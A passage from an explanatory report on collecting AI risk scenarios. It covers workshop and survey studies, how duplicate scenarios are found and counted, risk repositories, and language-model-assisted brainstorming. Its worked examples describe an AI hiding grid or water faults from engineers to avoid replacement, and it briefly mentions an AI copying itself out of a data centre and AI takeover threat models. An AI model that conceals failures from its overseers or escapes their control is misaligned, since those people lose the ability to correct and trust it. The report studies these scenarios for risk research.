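Some stories count in more than one cell. Many writers expected chatbots to help the people who used them, for example by giving advice or saving time at work, but hardly anyone expected society to benefit. If both expectations are right, people will keep using a technology they think is bad for society. This resembles Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility".

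Earlier assessments dealt mostly with tangible, measurable risks, but these writers also asked which skills people would lose and which activities should remain human. Some ideas came from only one person. One writer thought chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, and another thought birth rates would fall as users became isolated. An organiser who kept only the most common themes would lose both.

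The researchers also compared writers from different backgrounds. Undesirable impacts appeared in 59 per cent of the stories by White writers and 44 per cent of those by other writers. The difference was still statistically significant after they allowed for education, income, interest in AI and several other characteristics. This result surprised them, because AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour. Writers who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes were less likely to describe benefits (39 per cent, against 51 per cent of the others), but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

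The sample was too small for firm conclusions about any of these groups, but the result gives organisers reason not to assume that a person's background determines what they will write. An organiser who invited people of colour and expected warnings about AI might have received mostly hopeful stories.

### Asking who should act

Scenarios can also help people think about remedies. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) took ten harms from the news study's list. An expert on the team had adjusted the selection to favour harms that policy could reduce. Participants read short stories about these harms but did not write any. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories, because human writers tend to combine several harms in one plot.

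Forty people in the United States each read three stories. After each one, they named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. This produced about 480 suggestions. The researchers merged similar ones, such as those naming "Congress" and "Federal Government", leaving 228 pairs of an actor and an action. They left out some ideas that no policy could carry out, such as families helping relatives who were addicted to AI-generated content. This made the list more useful to officials but removed ideas drawn from everyday experience, which the study was meant to collect.

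Another 86 people then rated the pairs for agreement and priority. The first group had named the government more often than any other actor, in 27 per cent of the pairs. But among the five highest-priority pairs for each harm, only 10 per cent involved the government, while 36 per cent involved news publishers. Bans and strict limits on AI usually ranked near the bottom. Only one person's suggestion in the first survey was that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms, but the second group's average agreement with it was 6.24 out of 7. How often people suggest something is therefore a poor measure of how much others will value it.

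Participants also named actors that regulation tends to overlook, including schools, trade unions and local communities. The EU's AI Act, for example, assigns responsibility mainly to the companies that provide or use AI systems. Some of the participants' proposals needed an expert's attention. The researchers thought that simply hiring more fact-checkers was unrealistic, and that letting governments punish people for sharing false information could lead to censorship.

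### Writing and talking in groups

The survey participants worked alone. In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) had people write together in two online workshops on design fiction, which uses stories to explore how an imagined technology might fit into people's lives. The 10 participants were Black Americans under 35 who already used AI tools, and eight had a bachelor's degree. Each attended one 90-minute session.

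The researchers adapted a Surrealist drawing game in which several people draw parts of a figure without seeing the whole. One participant wrote the opening of a story, a second the climax and a third the ending, and each could read only selected parts of what the others had written. The group then discussed the finished stories, and the researchers later asked participants to comment on their interpretations.

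The prompt described a world in which people and AI live in harmony, but in many of the stories the technology breaks down. In one, a woman's smart glasses can't understand a stranger's accent, and the stranger storms off. A participant compared this with meeting people who don't understand her dialect. Another worried that people would stop speaking a small language if AI systems didn't support it.

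The participants may not have raised these concerns spontaneously, because the workshops began by reminding them of an earlier session where they had discussed cultural exclusion and the possible erasure of African American English. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether other writers given the same prompt would have written about as many breakdowns.

The stories are more distinctive in what happens after the failure. A student whose AI assistant fails goes back to a paper calendar and asks neighbours for help. A woman who loses the smart watch that runs her life learns to manage without it. The AI Safety Camp team, by contrast, ended its map where humans lose control. Writers who continue past the failure have to consider whether people can recover, which may determine whether an accident becomes a catastrophe.

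Most of these writers lived in Europe or the United States. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues organised discussions among laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan in July and August 2024 because debates on AI policy had taken place mainly among experts (*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, 2025). *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) covers a wider programme that also included India, Mexico and Bolivia, with 284 participants in all. Participants discussed what a desirable future with generative AI and facial processing technology would look like, explored the consequences of using the technology, assessed the risks, worked out who was involved and proposed measures.

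Holding similar discussions in several countries helps organisers tell which risks people worry about everywhere and which depend on local conditions. Even within the news study, writers from Poland connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine. But comparisons need care. The sessions in Nigeria, Germany and Japan lasted either six hours or three and a half, and people in the longer sessions may have raised more concerns simply because they had more time.

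### How much say participants have

Inviting people to take part doesn't necessarily give them much influence. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios and sorted them by how much power participants had.

| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rate, rank or comment on what they were shown | 21 |
| Include | Change the researchers' options or influence the outcome | 13 |
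| Collaborate | Help to create something, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the process and decide the outcome | 5 |

The other three papers involved no participants. Consultation was the most common level, used in 21 papers, and in 19 of these experts had written all the scenarios. Participants could say which scenarios worried them but had little opportunity to add their own. Consultation is a sensible way to collect ratings of plausibility or priority, but it is a poor way to widen the range of scenarios.

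Non-experts wrote all the scenarios in about a fifth of the 59 papers, including all five at the highest level. In one of those five, members of ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings together and discussed which technologies they wanted. That project grew out of years of collaboration, which few organisers of an afternoon workshop could match.

*Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) criticises the usual ways of assessing AI's effects, partly by asking who is in charge of identifying them. The same researchers' *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (2026) sets out a remedy in which people with varied experience write stories about a technology in the setting where people will use it, ideally before any harm occurs. It includes instructions for scientists,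 policymakers and legislators, some of whom need such methods because the AI Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risks. The separate *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes the aim as imagining possible outcomes that can guide decisions now, rather than predicting accurately.

The approach gives more people a chance to name a harm. However, the organisers still write the prompt, decide which stories describe the same impact and choose what to pass on. They could share some of that power by letting the writers check the labels or choose some of the scenarios to pass on.

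### Who decides what counts as an existential risk?

Cremer and Kemp made a more fundamental criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper about research on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They argued that the most influential approach to the subject, which they called "techno-utopian", depends on moral views that few people share. It combines the hope that technology will transform humanity with the beliefs that the best future is the one with the most total well-being and that the far future matters most.

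These views affect which scenarios people write. Suppose humanity gives up advanced AI and lives peacefully on Earth for a million years without settling other planets. Someone who wants civilisation to spread across the galaxy could call this an existential catastrophe, because trillions of possible people would never live. Many others would call it a success. If only the first kind of person sets the task, the story may appear in the collection as a disaster.

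Cremer and Kemp also warned that people who believe everything is at stake may support dangerous measures to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how extinction could happen from the ethics of why it would matter. They called for a more diverse field and more democratic policy decisions.

One reply is that the criticism has less force when a scenario ends with everyone dead. Almost every moral view treats that as terrible, so people don't need to care about the far future to be alarmed by Critch and Tsimerman's stories. A small community can also be right, and a vote won't settle technical questions such as whether an AI system could hide its goals from its developers. Wide participation also has drawbacks, since a public workshop is a bad place to work out how someone might make a pathogen.

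These replies support particular scenarios, but they don't show that the set is complete. A community can be right about every danger it has described and still overlook others because its members have similar training and interests. It can also give too much attention to the dangers it finds most interesting. Cremer and Kemp's case for diversity is therefore stronger for deciding what to investigate than for judging whether a technical step is possible.

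The studies of lay writers can't settle the dispute. They dealt mostly with everyday uses of AI, and none gave the same prompt about extinction to AI researchers and members of the public. A direct test would give both groups such a prompt, then ask people who didn't know who had written each story to code its causes and rate the plausibility of each step. Every prompt would need several writers from each group, so that one person with unusual ideas didn't determine the result.

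### Choosing the writers

Until someone runs such a test, organisers can choose people who know about the steps a scenario is likely to contain. A group writing about an AI-controlled power grid could include an AI researcher, an engineer who runs a grid and someone who depends on electrical medical equipment at home. Some researchers use language models to play people they haven't recruited, which a later section examines.

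Everyone should write a first version before reading background material, which may lead them all to the same few harms. The organisers can then explain what AI systems can do and give people time to revise. Experts should comment on technical steps but not choose which scenarios are kept. If an expert says a step is impossible, the writer can look for another way to reach the same harm.

None of these studies can show which imagined impacts will occur, or whether one group predicts better than another. The news stories were set in 2028, so researchers will soon be able to check them. They would need to score all 119, including the dull ones, and give more credit for a harm that few people expected than for one that was already in the news. Even then, a harm that hasn't happened may have been a bad guess, or somebody may have prevented it.

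## How is repetition found, counted and removed?

Some entries will repeat others, however carefully organisers choose the writers. Removing the repeats makes a collection easier to use, but merging entries too freely loses distinct scenarios that only look alike. It helps to count the repeats before removing them, because the count gives a rough idea of how many scenarios the group has yet to write.

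### What counts as a repeat

Two entries can use nearly the same words. They can also describe the same causal path in different settings, or reach the same outcome by different paths. These four invented entries include an example of each:

| Name | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grid cover-up | An AI that runs a country's power grid hides faults from the engineers because it expects them to replace it. The faults build up until the grid fails for months. |
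| Reworded grid cover-up | Expecting staff to replace it, the AI in charge of a national power grid conceals its faults from them. Eventually the whole grid goes down for months. |
| Water cover-up | An AI that runs a country's water supply hides contamination from the engineers because it expects them to replace it. The contamination spreads until nobody has safe water. |
| Grid attack | Criminals use an AI to break into the control systems of a country's power grid and wreck its largest transformers. The grid fails for months. |

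The reworded entry adds nothing, so an editor can merge it with the original. The water cover-up moves the same events to another industry. In both scenarios, an AI conceals a problem to avoid replacement, and people rely on its reports and discover the problem too late. An editor should usually merge these too and list water as a second setting.

The grid attack and the grid cover-up end the same way, but they should stay separate because their causes and remedies differ. Independent inspections would reveal the hidden faults but wouldn't stop the criminals. Merging the two would produce something like "AI causes a long power cut", which doesn't explain how it happens.

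A useful test for repetition is whether the same action at the same step would prevent both disasters. The setting sometimes changes the answer. If the water company's staff already test samples by hand every day, the writer will have to explain how the AI gets round the tests, which would probably make it a separate scenario.

Research on existential risk also describes different paths to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists four: an AI with misaligned goals acting autonomously, people using AI to do harm, failures inside organisations, and competition to deploy AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive catastrophe with one that builds up over time. An editor who merged scenarios that end the same way would reduce all of these to "AI causes human extinction".

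### Preventing repeats while people write

Organisers can assign each writer a different topic, such as a cell in a grid, so that nobody has to read the others' work to avoid repeating it. Some scenarios will still repeat each other, since two people assigned "electricity" and "water" could easily both write about a cover-up.

A running list suits a collection that grows over months, like *60+ Possible Futures*. Contributors check the list before they add anything, which prevents most duplicates. But people who have just read 50 entries may think of similar ones, as the experiments on fixation suggest. A running list also makes it impossible to count how many people had the same idea. If ten people think of an AI-designed pandemic and nine of them find it on the list, the collection records it once.

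The third option is blind writing, in which writers don't see each other's entries and editors merge the duplicates afterwards. This creates the most duplicates and the most work for editors, but it prevents writers from fixating on other people's entries and records how often each idea came up.

Groups therefore have to choose between fewer duplicates and less fixation. Duplicates are usually the smaller problem, because an editor can remove them later but can't recover a scenario that nobody wrote. This is another reason to keep the first round blind.

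It's also possible to show the list to an editor but not to the writers. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system with this design, which writes scenarios for testing how AI models behave. The AI agent that drafts a scenario doesn't see any earlier ones, so that it won't produce minor variations on them. A critique agent compares the draft with the scenarios already approved. If the draft is too similar to one of them, the critique agent returns it with specific instructions for revision, and the system can suggest a field that no scenario has used yet.

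Two people could do the same job in a workshop. They would tell a writer that an entry resembles an existing one and ask for a different cause, without showing the writer the other entry.

### Grouping entries by hand

The simplest way to find repeats afterwards is affinity grouping. The organisers print each entry on a card, and people move similar cards together without agreeing on categories beforehand. They name each group, then decide which entries within it describe the same scenario.

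Comparing entries by hand works well for a few dozen but becomes difficult with hundreds. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, studied 1,368 ideas for products and businesses in five collections. A collection of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 290 ideas had 41,905. They calculated that having three people judge every pair in all five collections would take a combined 2,500 hours, even at 15 seconds a pair.

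Instead, each rater received a list of 68 to 85 ideas, grouped the similar ones, and then marked any that were "identical or essentially identical". In trials, people with longer lists had trouble remembering the ideas well enough to group them. The lists overlapped, so most pairs of ideas appeared on several lists. There were 230 lists, and most took 30 to 50 minutes, or roughly 150 hours in total.

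Raters interpreted "identical" differently, and one grouped 49 ideas together as identical. Kornish and Ulrich left out the very largest groups, then counted two ideas as identical if at least half of the raters who saw both had said so. They repeated the count with a threshold of 70 per cent.

Kornish and Ulrich also found chains, where one idea matches a second and the second matches a third, but the first and third have little in common. One chain connected "Backpack/Umbrella" with "Hands Free Coffee Sleeve". To avoid merging such ideas, they counted a group as one idea only if every member matched every other. Editors of scenarios should follow the same rule.

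### Finding similar entries with embeddings

Software can find likely repeats much faster. A language model first turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths:

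cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … . A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In the made-up example below, each entry has three numbers, which show how much it concerns electricity, water and concealment. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning.

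| Entry | Electricity | Water | Concealment | Similarity to the grid cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cover-up | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Reworded grid cover-up | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Grid attack | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Water cover-up | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |

For the grid attack, the multiplication gives 3×3 + 1×1 + 2×0 = 10. The lengths are √14 and √10, or about 3.74 and 3.16, and 10 divided by their product is 0.85.

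An editor has to choose a threshold above which two entries count as possible repeats. At 0.9, the editor would catch the reworded entry but miss the water cover-up. At 0.7, the editor would catch both but also flag the grid attack. No threshold sorts all three correctly, because the grid attack, which shares a setting with the original, scores higher than the water cover-up, which shares the original's cause.

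Chains are a problem here too. At a threshold of 0.8, the grid cover-up matches both its reworded version and the grid attack, but those two score only 0.73 with each other. A program that merged chains of matches would combine all three.

Kumarage and colleagues' system adds tags to the embeddings to catch scenarios that repeat the same mechanism in different settings. One tag marks scenarios in which monitoring is offline, and another marks those in which a supervisor tells the AI to do something unethical. Workshop organisers could instead summarise each entry in one line without its setting, such as "an AI hides its failures to avoid replacement", and compare the summaries.

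A threshold that is too high leaves repeats in the collection, which wastes readers' time. If the threshold is too low and the software merges entries automatically, different scenarios disappear and probably nobody will notice. Setting the threshold low and having people check every pair the software flags is therefore safer. A collection of 120 entries contains 7,140 pairs. If the software flags 200 of them, one person can check them all in under two hours at 30 seconds each.

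There is no standard similarity score above which two scenarios count as repeats, because different embedding models give different scores to the same pair. Organisers can have two people judge a sample of pairs, including some with low scores, and choose a threshold that misses few of the repeats those people find.

### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

Suppose 12 people write ten entries each without seeing each other's work. Editors merge the 120 entries into 70 distinct scenarios, of which 45 appear once, 15 appear twice and 10 appear three or more times. Merging removes 50 of the 120 entries, a redundancy of about 42 per cent. These counts can also help the organisers decide whether to ask for more entries.

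The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next entry will be new as the share of entries that match no other entry in the collection. Here that is 45 of 120, or 37.5 per cent. The reasoning is to treat an entry picked at random as if it had arrived last. It would have been new only if none of the other 119 matched it, which is true of 45 entries. At that rate, another eight entries would add about three new scenarios.

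The Chao1 estimate gives a minimum for the total number of scenarios, including those nobody has written yet. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in a place from the ones they have caught.

The formula is easiest to understand if every scenario is equally likely to occur to someone. Let λ be the average number of times a scenario appears in a collection of this size. If appearances are random, the number of scenarios that appear twice should be about λ/2 times the number that appear once. Here 15 is a third of 45, so λ is about 2/3. The number that appear once should in turn be about λ times the number that never appear. That makes the number missing 45 ÷ 2/3, or about 67. In general, if f₁ scenarios appear once and f₂ appear twice:

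minimum total = distinct scenarios + f₁² / (2f₂) = 70 + 45² / (2 × 15) ≈ 137

Some scenarios come to mind much more easily than others. The obscure ones are more likely to be missing than the calculation assumes, so its result is a minimum. By this estimate, the group has found at most about half of the scenarios it could write.

The result depends heavily on how the editors merged the entries. If they decided that ten of the 45 single entries were five pairs of repeats, there would be 65 distinct scenarios, with 35 appearing once and 20 twice. The estimated minimum would drop from 137 to 96. The calculation is therefore worth doing with both a strict and a loose definition of a repeat.

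Both estimates treat the entries as independent draws from the same pool of ideas. Writers who share a background break this assumption, since the same report can lead several of them to the same scenario. The repeats then make it look as if few scenarios remain, when the group has only nearly run out of its own ideas. An engineer who runs a power grid might add 20 more scenarios in an afternoon. Kornish and Ulrich similarly note that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would all suggest different surgical instruments.

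People also avoid repeating themselves, which can make the estimates too high. Kornish and Ulrich simulated this for people who contributed five ideas each and found that it hardly mattered. It could matter more here, because each person wrote ten entries and the pool may be much smaller. A running list would make both estimates useless if contributors never added anything already on it, because every scenario would appear exactly once. Good-Turing would then give a 100 per cent chance that the next entry was new, and the Chao1 formula would divide by zero.

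Organisers can test whether a shared background limited the first group's ideas by giving the same task to a second group with different jobs and reading habits. If 37.5 per cent of further entries were expected to be new, but 70 per cent of the second group's are, the first group was drawing on too narrow a range of ideas.

### How often do independent ideas repeat?

Kornish and Ulrich's five collections came from students, about half of them mid-career professionals, in courses on product development and innovation. Each student worked alone and typically submitted five ideas. To estimate how many ideas remained, Kornish and Ulrich used a model from wildlife ecology, which can estimate the number of fish in a lake when someone catches them one at a time and puts each one back. The more often the same fish turns up again, the fewer fish there probably are.

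In this model, the chance that the next idea is new after n ideas is p(n) = e^(−an), where a measures how quickly new ideas run out. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of different ideas:

u(n) = (1 − e^(−an)) / a

The estimated total is T = 1/a, since u(n) approaches 1/a as n grows. Kornish and Ulrich knew n and u for each collection, so they could solve for a. The table uses their stricter threshold, which counted two ideas as identical only if at least 70 per cent of the raters who saw both agreed.

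| Subject | Ideas | Different ideas | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 (95%) | 2,165 | 1,205–3,704 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 (96%) | 2,735 | 1,493–4,762 |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 271 (93%) | 2,115 | 1,333–3,333 |
| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 267 (93%) | 2,056 | 1,299–3,226 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 (87%) | 1,103 | 806–1,493 |

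The students rarely duplicated each other's work, even though none of them could see what the others had written. Repeats were most common for classroom technologies, the narrowest subject. A group writing about AI risk in general may therefore see few exact repeats, while one writing only about AI and power grids should expect more.

The model assumes that every idea is equally likely. In the earlier example, with 70 distinct scenarios from 120 entries, it would give a total of about 100, well below Chao1's minimum of 137. The total is lower because ten scenarios appeared three or more times and made up many of the entries. If all ideas were equally likely, that much repetition would suggest that few remained to be found. When Kornish and Ulrich allowed some ideas to be more common than others, using the pattern in their own data, their totals rose by only 4 to 10 per cent.

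The definition of a repeat made much more difference to the estimates. Kornish and Ulrich also counted the different ideas under the looser threshold, which required half of the raters to agree. Putting those counts into the same formula cuts the estimate for the 2008 student products from 2,115 to about 1,000, and the one for classroom technologies from 1,103 to about 400. Each total is best read as a rough estimate under one definition of "identical".

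Kornish and Ulrich then grouped similar ideas and estimated how many groups there were. The 290 student products from 2008 included only about 13 per cent of the ideas estimated to exist, but they covered 147 of an estimated 225 specific needs, such as ways to carry small items when travelling, and 88 of about 103 broader categories, such as travel. A collection of scenarios could likewise cover nearly every broad type of risk and still miss most of the ways each could happen. Anyone reporting its coverage should say which level they mean.

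### When does repetition mean something?

If six of 12 people who wrote without seeing each other's work describe an AI copying itself out of a company's data centre, the idea clearly comes to mind easily in that group. Each of the six might have worked it out separately from what they know about computer security, or they might all have read the same book and be remembering one author's reasoning.

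Kornish and Ulrich found that people in the two courses on products for students reached the same ideas separately. The courses had the same brief but no participants in common. In both, about 5 per cent of the ideas were for bathrooms, 10 to 15 per cent were about food and drink, and 2 to 3 per cent were ways to carry small things such as keys. The ideas probably overlapped because students live in similar rooms and have similar problems. However, the first group had many ideas about cycling and the second had almost none.

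Kornish and Ulrich tested whether ideas were better when the collection contained many similar ones. For each idea, they collected 10 to 20 ratings from other students on a ten-point scale. They compared the ratings with the number of similar ideas, using a narrow and a broad definition of similarity for each of the five collections. In five of these ten tests, ideas in larger groups received higher ratings, although one of the five results was only weakly significant. Unusual ideas were not rated significantly higher in any test. The effect was small. In the collection where it was largest, having five more similar ideas was associated with a rating about a third of a point higher.

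The result is also hard to apply to risk scenarios. If many students want a better way to store cables, a product that does this will probably sell, so repetition is evidence of value. The raters, who were students on the same courses, may also have liked common ideas because they had the same problems. But an AI disaster doesn't become more likely because many people can imagine it. Misuse is a partial exception. If six people at a workshop think of the same way to commit fraud with a chatbot, criminals may well think of it too.

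Organisers can look for shared reading by asking writers where each idea came from. If four of the six writers took the data-centre story from the same report, the group has at most three independent sources for it. Matching details that the plot doesn't need also suggest shared reading. People who reason separately may arrive at the same mechanism, but they are unlikely to choose the same year and unusual hiding place for the copies. A second group that doesn't follow AI news provides another check, although films and television reach almost everybody.

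Each merged scenario should show how many original entries it combines and where they came from. The count helps in deciding which ideas to investigate, but it is a poor measure of their importance, as it was for the remedies in Barnett and colleagues' survey.

### Merging across the field

Researchers face the same problem when they combine published lists of AI risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) put every risk from the existing classifications they collected into one database. The first version had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). A 2026 revision of the paper describes a version with 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

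The count of 1,725 can include the same risk many times, because the team tried to copy each risk as its original authors presented it and counted both categories and subcategories. If ten documents list invasion of privacy, it can appear ten times or more. The team also gives a good reason to be careful about merging entries. Some authors use "privacy" to mean that a model might leak personal information from its training data, while others mean freedom from government surveillance. Merging entries by name would combine these two risks and miss cases where authors use different names for the same risk.

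Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries instead. One classification records who or what causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional and whether it occurs before or after developers release the system. The other has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Both cover-ups would probably fall in its subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and the grid attack in the one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That correctly separates the cover-ups from the grid attack, but the cover-ups would share their subdomain with almost every other story about a misaligned AI. Each subdomain has more than 60 entries on average, so someone looking for particular causal paths would still have to read the entries.

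One reviewer sorted each entry, discussing it with the team where necessary, and the team hasn't formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. The database is a more reliable guide to what people have written about. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. More than three quarters of documents discuss failures of AI systems, while 7 per cent discuss risks from several AI systems interacting and 3 per cent discuss the welfare of AI systems. These figures measure how much attention each topic gets, which may partly reflect authors reading the same work. For example, the collection includes several similar classifications of language-model risks, which shouldn't count as independent evidence that those risks matter most.

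A newer project reviews "threat models", which the Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem* defines as the causal mechanisms and pathways through which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. The Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, is working on the review with MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and asked experts to suggest anything missing. They include documents that propose or substantially develop a threat model, or a way of classifying threat models, and exclude those that only cite other people's. This should stop a popular threat model from being counted again each time someone mentions it.

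The Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations* says that researchers often talk past each other because they assume different threat models without stating them. One may be thinking of an AI that improves itself and takes over, and another of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence. After the review, the team wants to identify the assumptions on which researchers disagree, then work out which safety research and government policies would help against each threat. The reviewers therefore need to merge enough threat models to keep the list usable, but not so many that they hide those disagreements.

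A Russian-language news article, *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ* ("95 scenarios of existential risks linked to AI"), describes a similar analysis published by AIxrisks. The researchers examined 3,184 documents, selected 58 and found 95 scenarios, which they sorted into eight categories. AI takes control of the future in 60 of the 95, through routes that include a single dominant system, several systems that coordinate, and people who gradually hand over their authority. Each route would require different actions to prevent it, so they shouldn't be merged into one scenario. The count of 60 also doesn't show that AI taking control is the most likely kind of catastrophe. Anyone who wanted to use it as evidence would first have to find out how many of the 58 documents drew on the same few sources.

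## What changes when language models take part?

A language model can write a hundred entries in a few minutes, so a group that uses one will rarely run short of them. Those entries may cover possibilities the group would have missed, or they may repeat the ones that come to mind most easily. In experiments published in 2026, people who had help from a model generally listed more risks, but the evidence that models make a collection more varied is weaker. Nearly all of that evidence concerns risks described in one sentence, which a writer would still have to turn into scenarios.

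### Early tools for one user

The first tools of this kind helped one developer think about one product. With AHA!, from 2023, a developer describes a planned AI system, and a language model writes examples of how that system's failures could harm particular groups of people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) lists AHA! among the tools meant to widen the range of consequences that developers consider.

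Farsight, a tool from 2024, runs while a developer drafts the instructions for a new AI application. According to *RiskLens* (2026), the tool uses embeddings to find reports of past incidents that resemble the draft. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, all of which the developer can edit. In the *Farsight* (2024) user study, 42 participants listed 895 different harms for features such as an email summariser, including some they thought of themselves and others they selected from the tool's suggestions.

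One of these harms was that the summary could leave out a crucial part of an email. To turn that into a scenario, a writer would have to decide what was missing, who relied on the summary and what they did as a result.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reviewed eight studies of tools for assessing the impact of AI. All the tools served individuals, and none had features for teams thinking aloud together.

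### Better ideas, but more of the same ones

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reported that people who use ChatGPT produce less varied sets of ideas. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) cites this finding along with other research in which models kept returning to stereotypes and common patterns. When asked for AI risks, for example, models often list privacy and bias.

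The loss of variety is hard for any one writer to notice. Suppose 12 people each ask the same model for a scenario, and a third of its answers are about AI-designed pandemics. On average, four of the 12 will receive a pandemic story. Each story may be better than what that person would have written alone, and none of the four sees the others' stories. An editor can see the repeats only after putting the entries together, and they all come from one source, like stories taken from the same report.

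Newer, more capable models can list more consequences without covering a much wider range of subjects. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, ran the same brainstorming task ten times on each of three models. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 listed an average of 81 and 84 consequences per run, and the more capable GPT-5 listed 122. Social consequences dominated all three models' lists, and environmental ones were almost entirely absent.

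That comparison sorted consequences into broad categories, so it could have missed greater variety within them. All three models, like those in the other experiments below, date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Better models will probably make fewer factual mistakes, but they could still make a collection of scenarios less varied if everyone asks the same model the same question.

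### Teams that could ask a model for help

Govers and colleagues studied teams assessing an imaginary AI product. Each team listed the product's benefits and risks, then proposed ways to reduce the risks (mitigations). The researchers held 15 workshops in Cambridge, Oxford and London in June and July 2025. Each workshop had four to seven people and lasted 105 minutes. All the participants had degrees, and most were researchers or worked in the private sector.

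The researchers used the first five workshops, with 28 people, to help design an AI tool for an online whiteboard. Participants in the first two workshops had no AI, and some said they would like it as an extra team member. So the researchers built a tool based on GPT-4.1 that posted an idea of its own every few minutes. People in the next three workshops found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". They wanted the tool to wait until someone asked, and to give hints instead of complete ideas early in the session. The final version could suggest a gap in three to five words, write or refine an idea on request, group similar notes and look up related incidents.

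The other ten workshops, with 54 people, compared teams that had the final tool with teams that had no AI. Six teams assessed a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four assessed a medical system that allocates kidneys for transplant. The chatbot teams used free-form brainstorming, a Futures Wheel or empathy mapping. In empathy mapping, a team chooses one person it can easily relate to and one it can't, then writes down what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel about the product. The kidney teams used only the wheel and empathy mapping.

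| Number listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with AI listed 48 per cent more items for the chatbot. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report a 22 per cent increase, but their own counts give 41 per cent. The 22 per cent figure matches the increase in benefits alone.

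The number of risks, which is the relevant count for someone collecting risk scenarios, rose by only 20 per cent for the chatbot and 10 per cent for the kidney system. About half of the extra items for the chatbot were benefits, and three quarters of the extra items for the kidney system were mitigations.

Five experts rated each item. These are the average ratings for risks:

| Rating | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, no AI |
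|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Easy to engage with (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Specific to this product (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, risks from teams with AI scored higher on the first four measures but about the same on the two creativity measures. For the kidney system, the risks were more specific to the product, which was the only statistically significant difference. The mitigations were also slightly more effective, at 3.85 against 3.68 out of 5. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. Few people know how hospitals allocate kidneys, while most can imagine talking to a chatbot.

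Teams with AI had more ideas, and the average uniqueness of those ideas was no lower. The researchers also argue that the ideas must therefore have been diverse, but this doesn't follow. The uniqueness ratings measured whether an item was specific to the product, so ten versions of one chatbot risk could all score well.

Every comparison in the study is uncertain because only one team worked under each combination of product, method and AI use. Teams used three methods for the chatbot and two for the kidney product, each with and without AI, which made ten workshops. The chatbot results therefore compare three teams with three others, and the kidney results compare two with two. A single talkative or well-informed team could have produced much of the difference. The analysis drew on hundreds of ratings, but ratings of the same team's ideas are not independent evidence about AI, so the results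 look more certain than they are.

Team size may also have mattered. The kidney teams with AI had seven members each, while those without it had six and five. Per person, the increase in items was about 11 per cent, compared with 41 per cent before adjusting for team size.

Teams that used AI still did their own thinking. Fewer than a quarter of their final ideas came directly from the tool, so they must have written at least 285 items themselves, compared with 261 for the teams without AI.

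### Did structured methods help?

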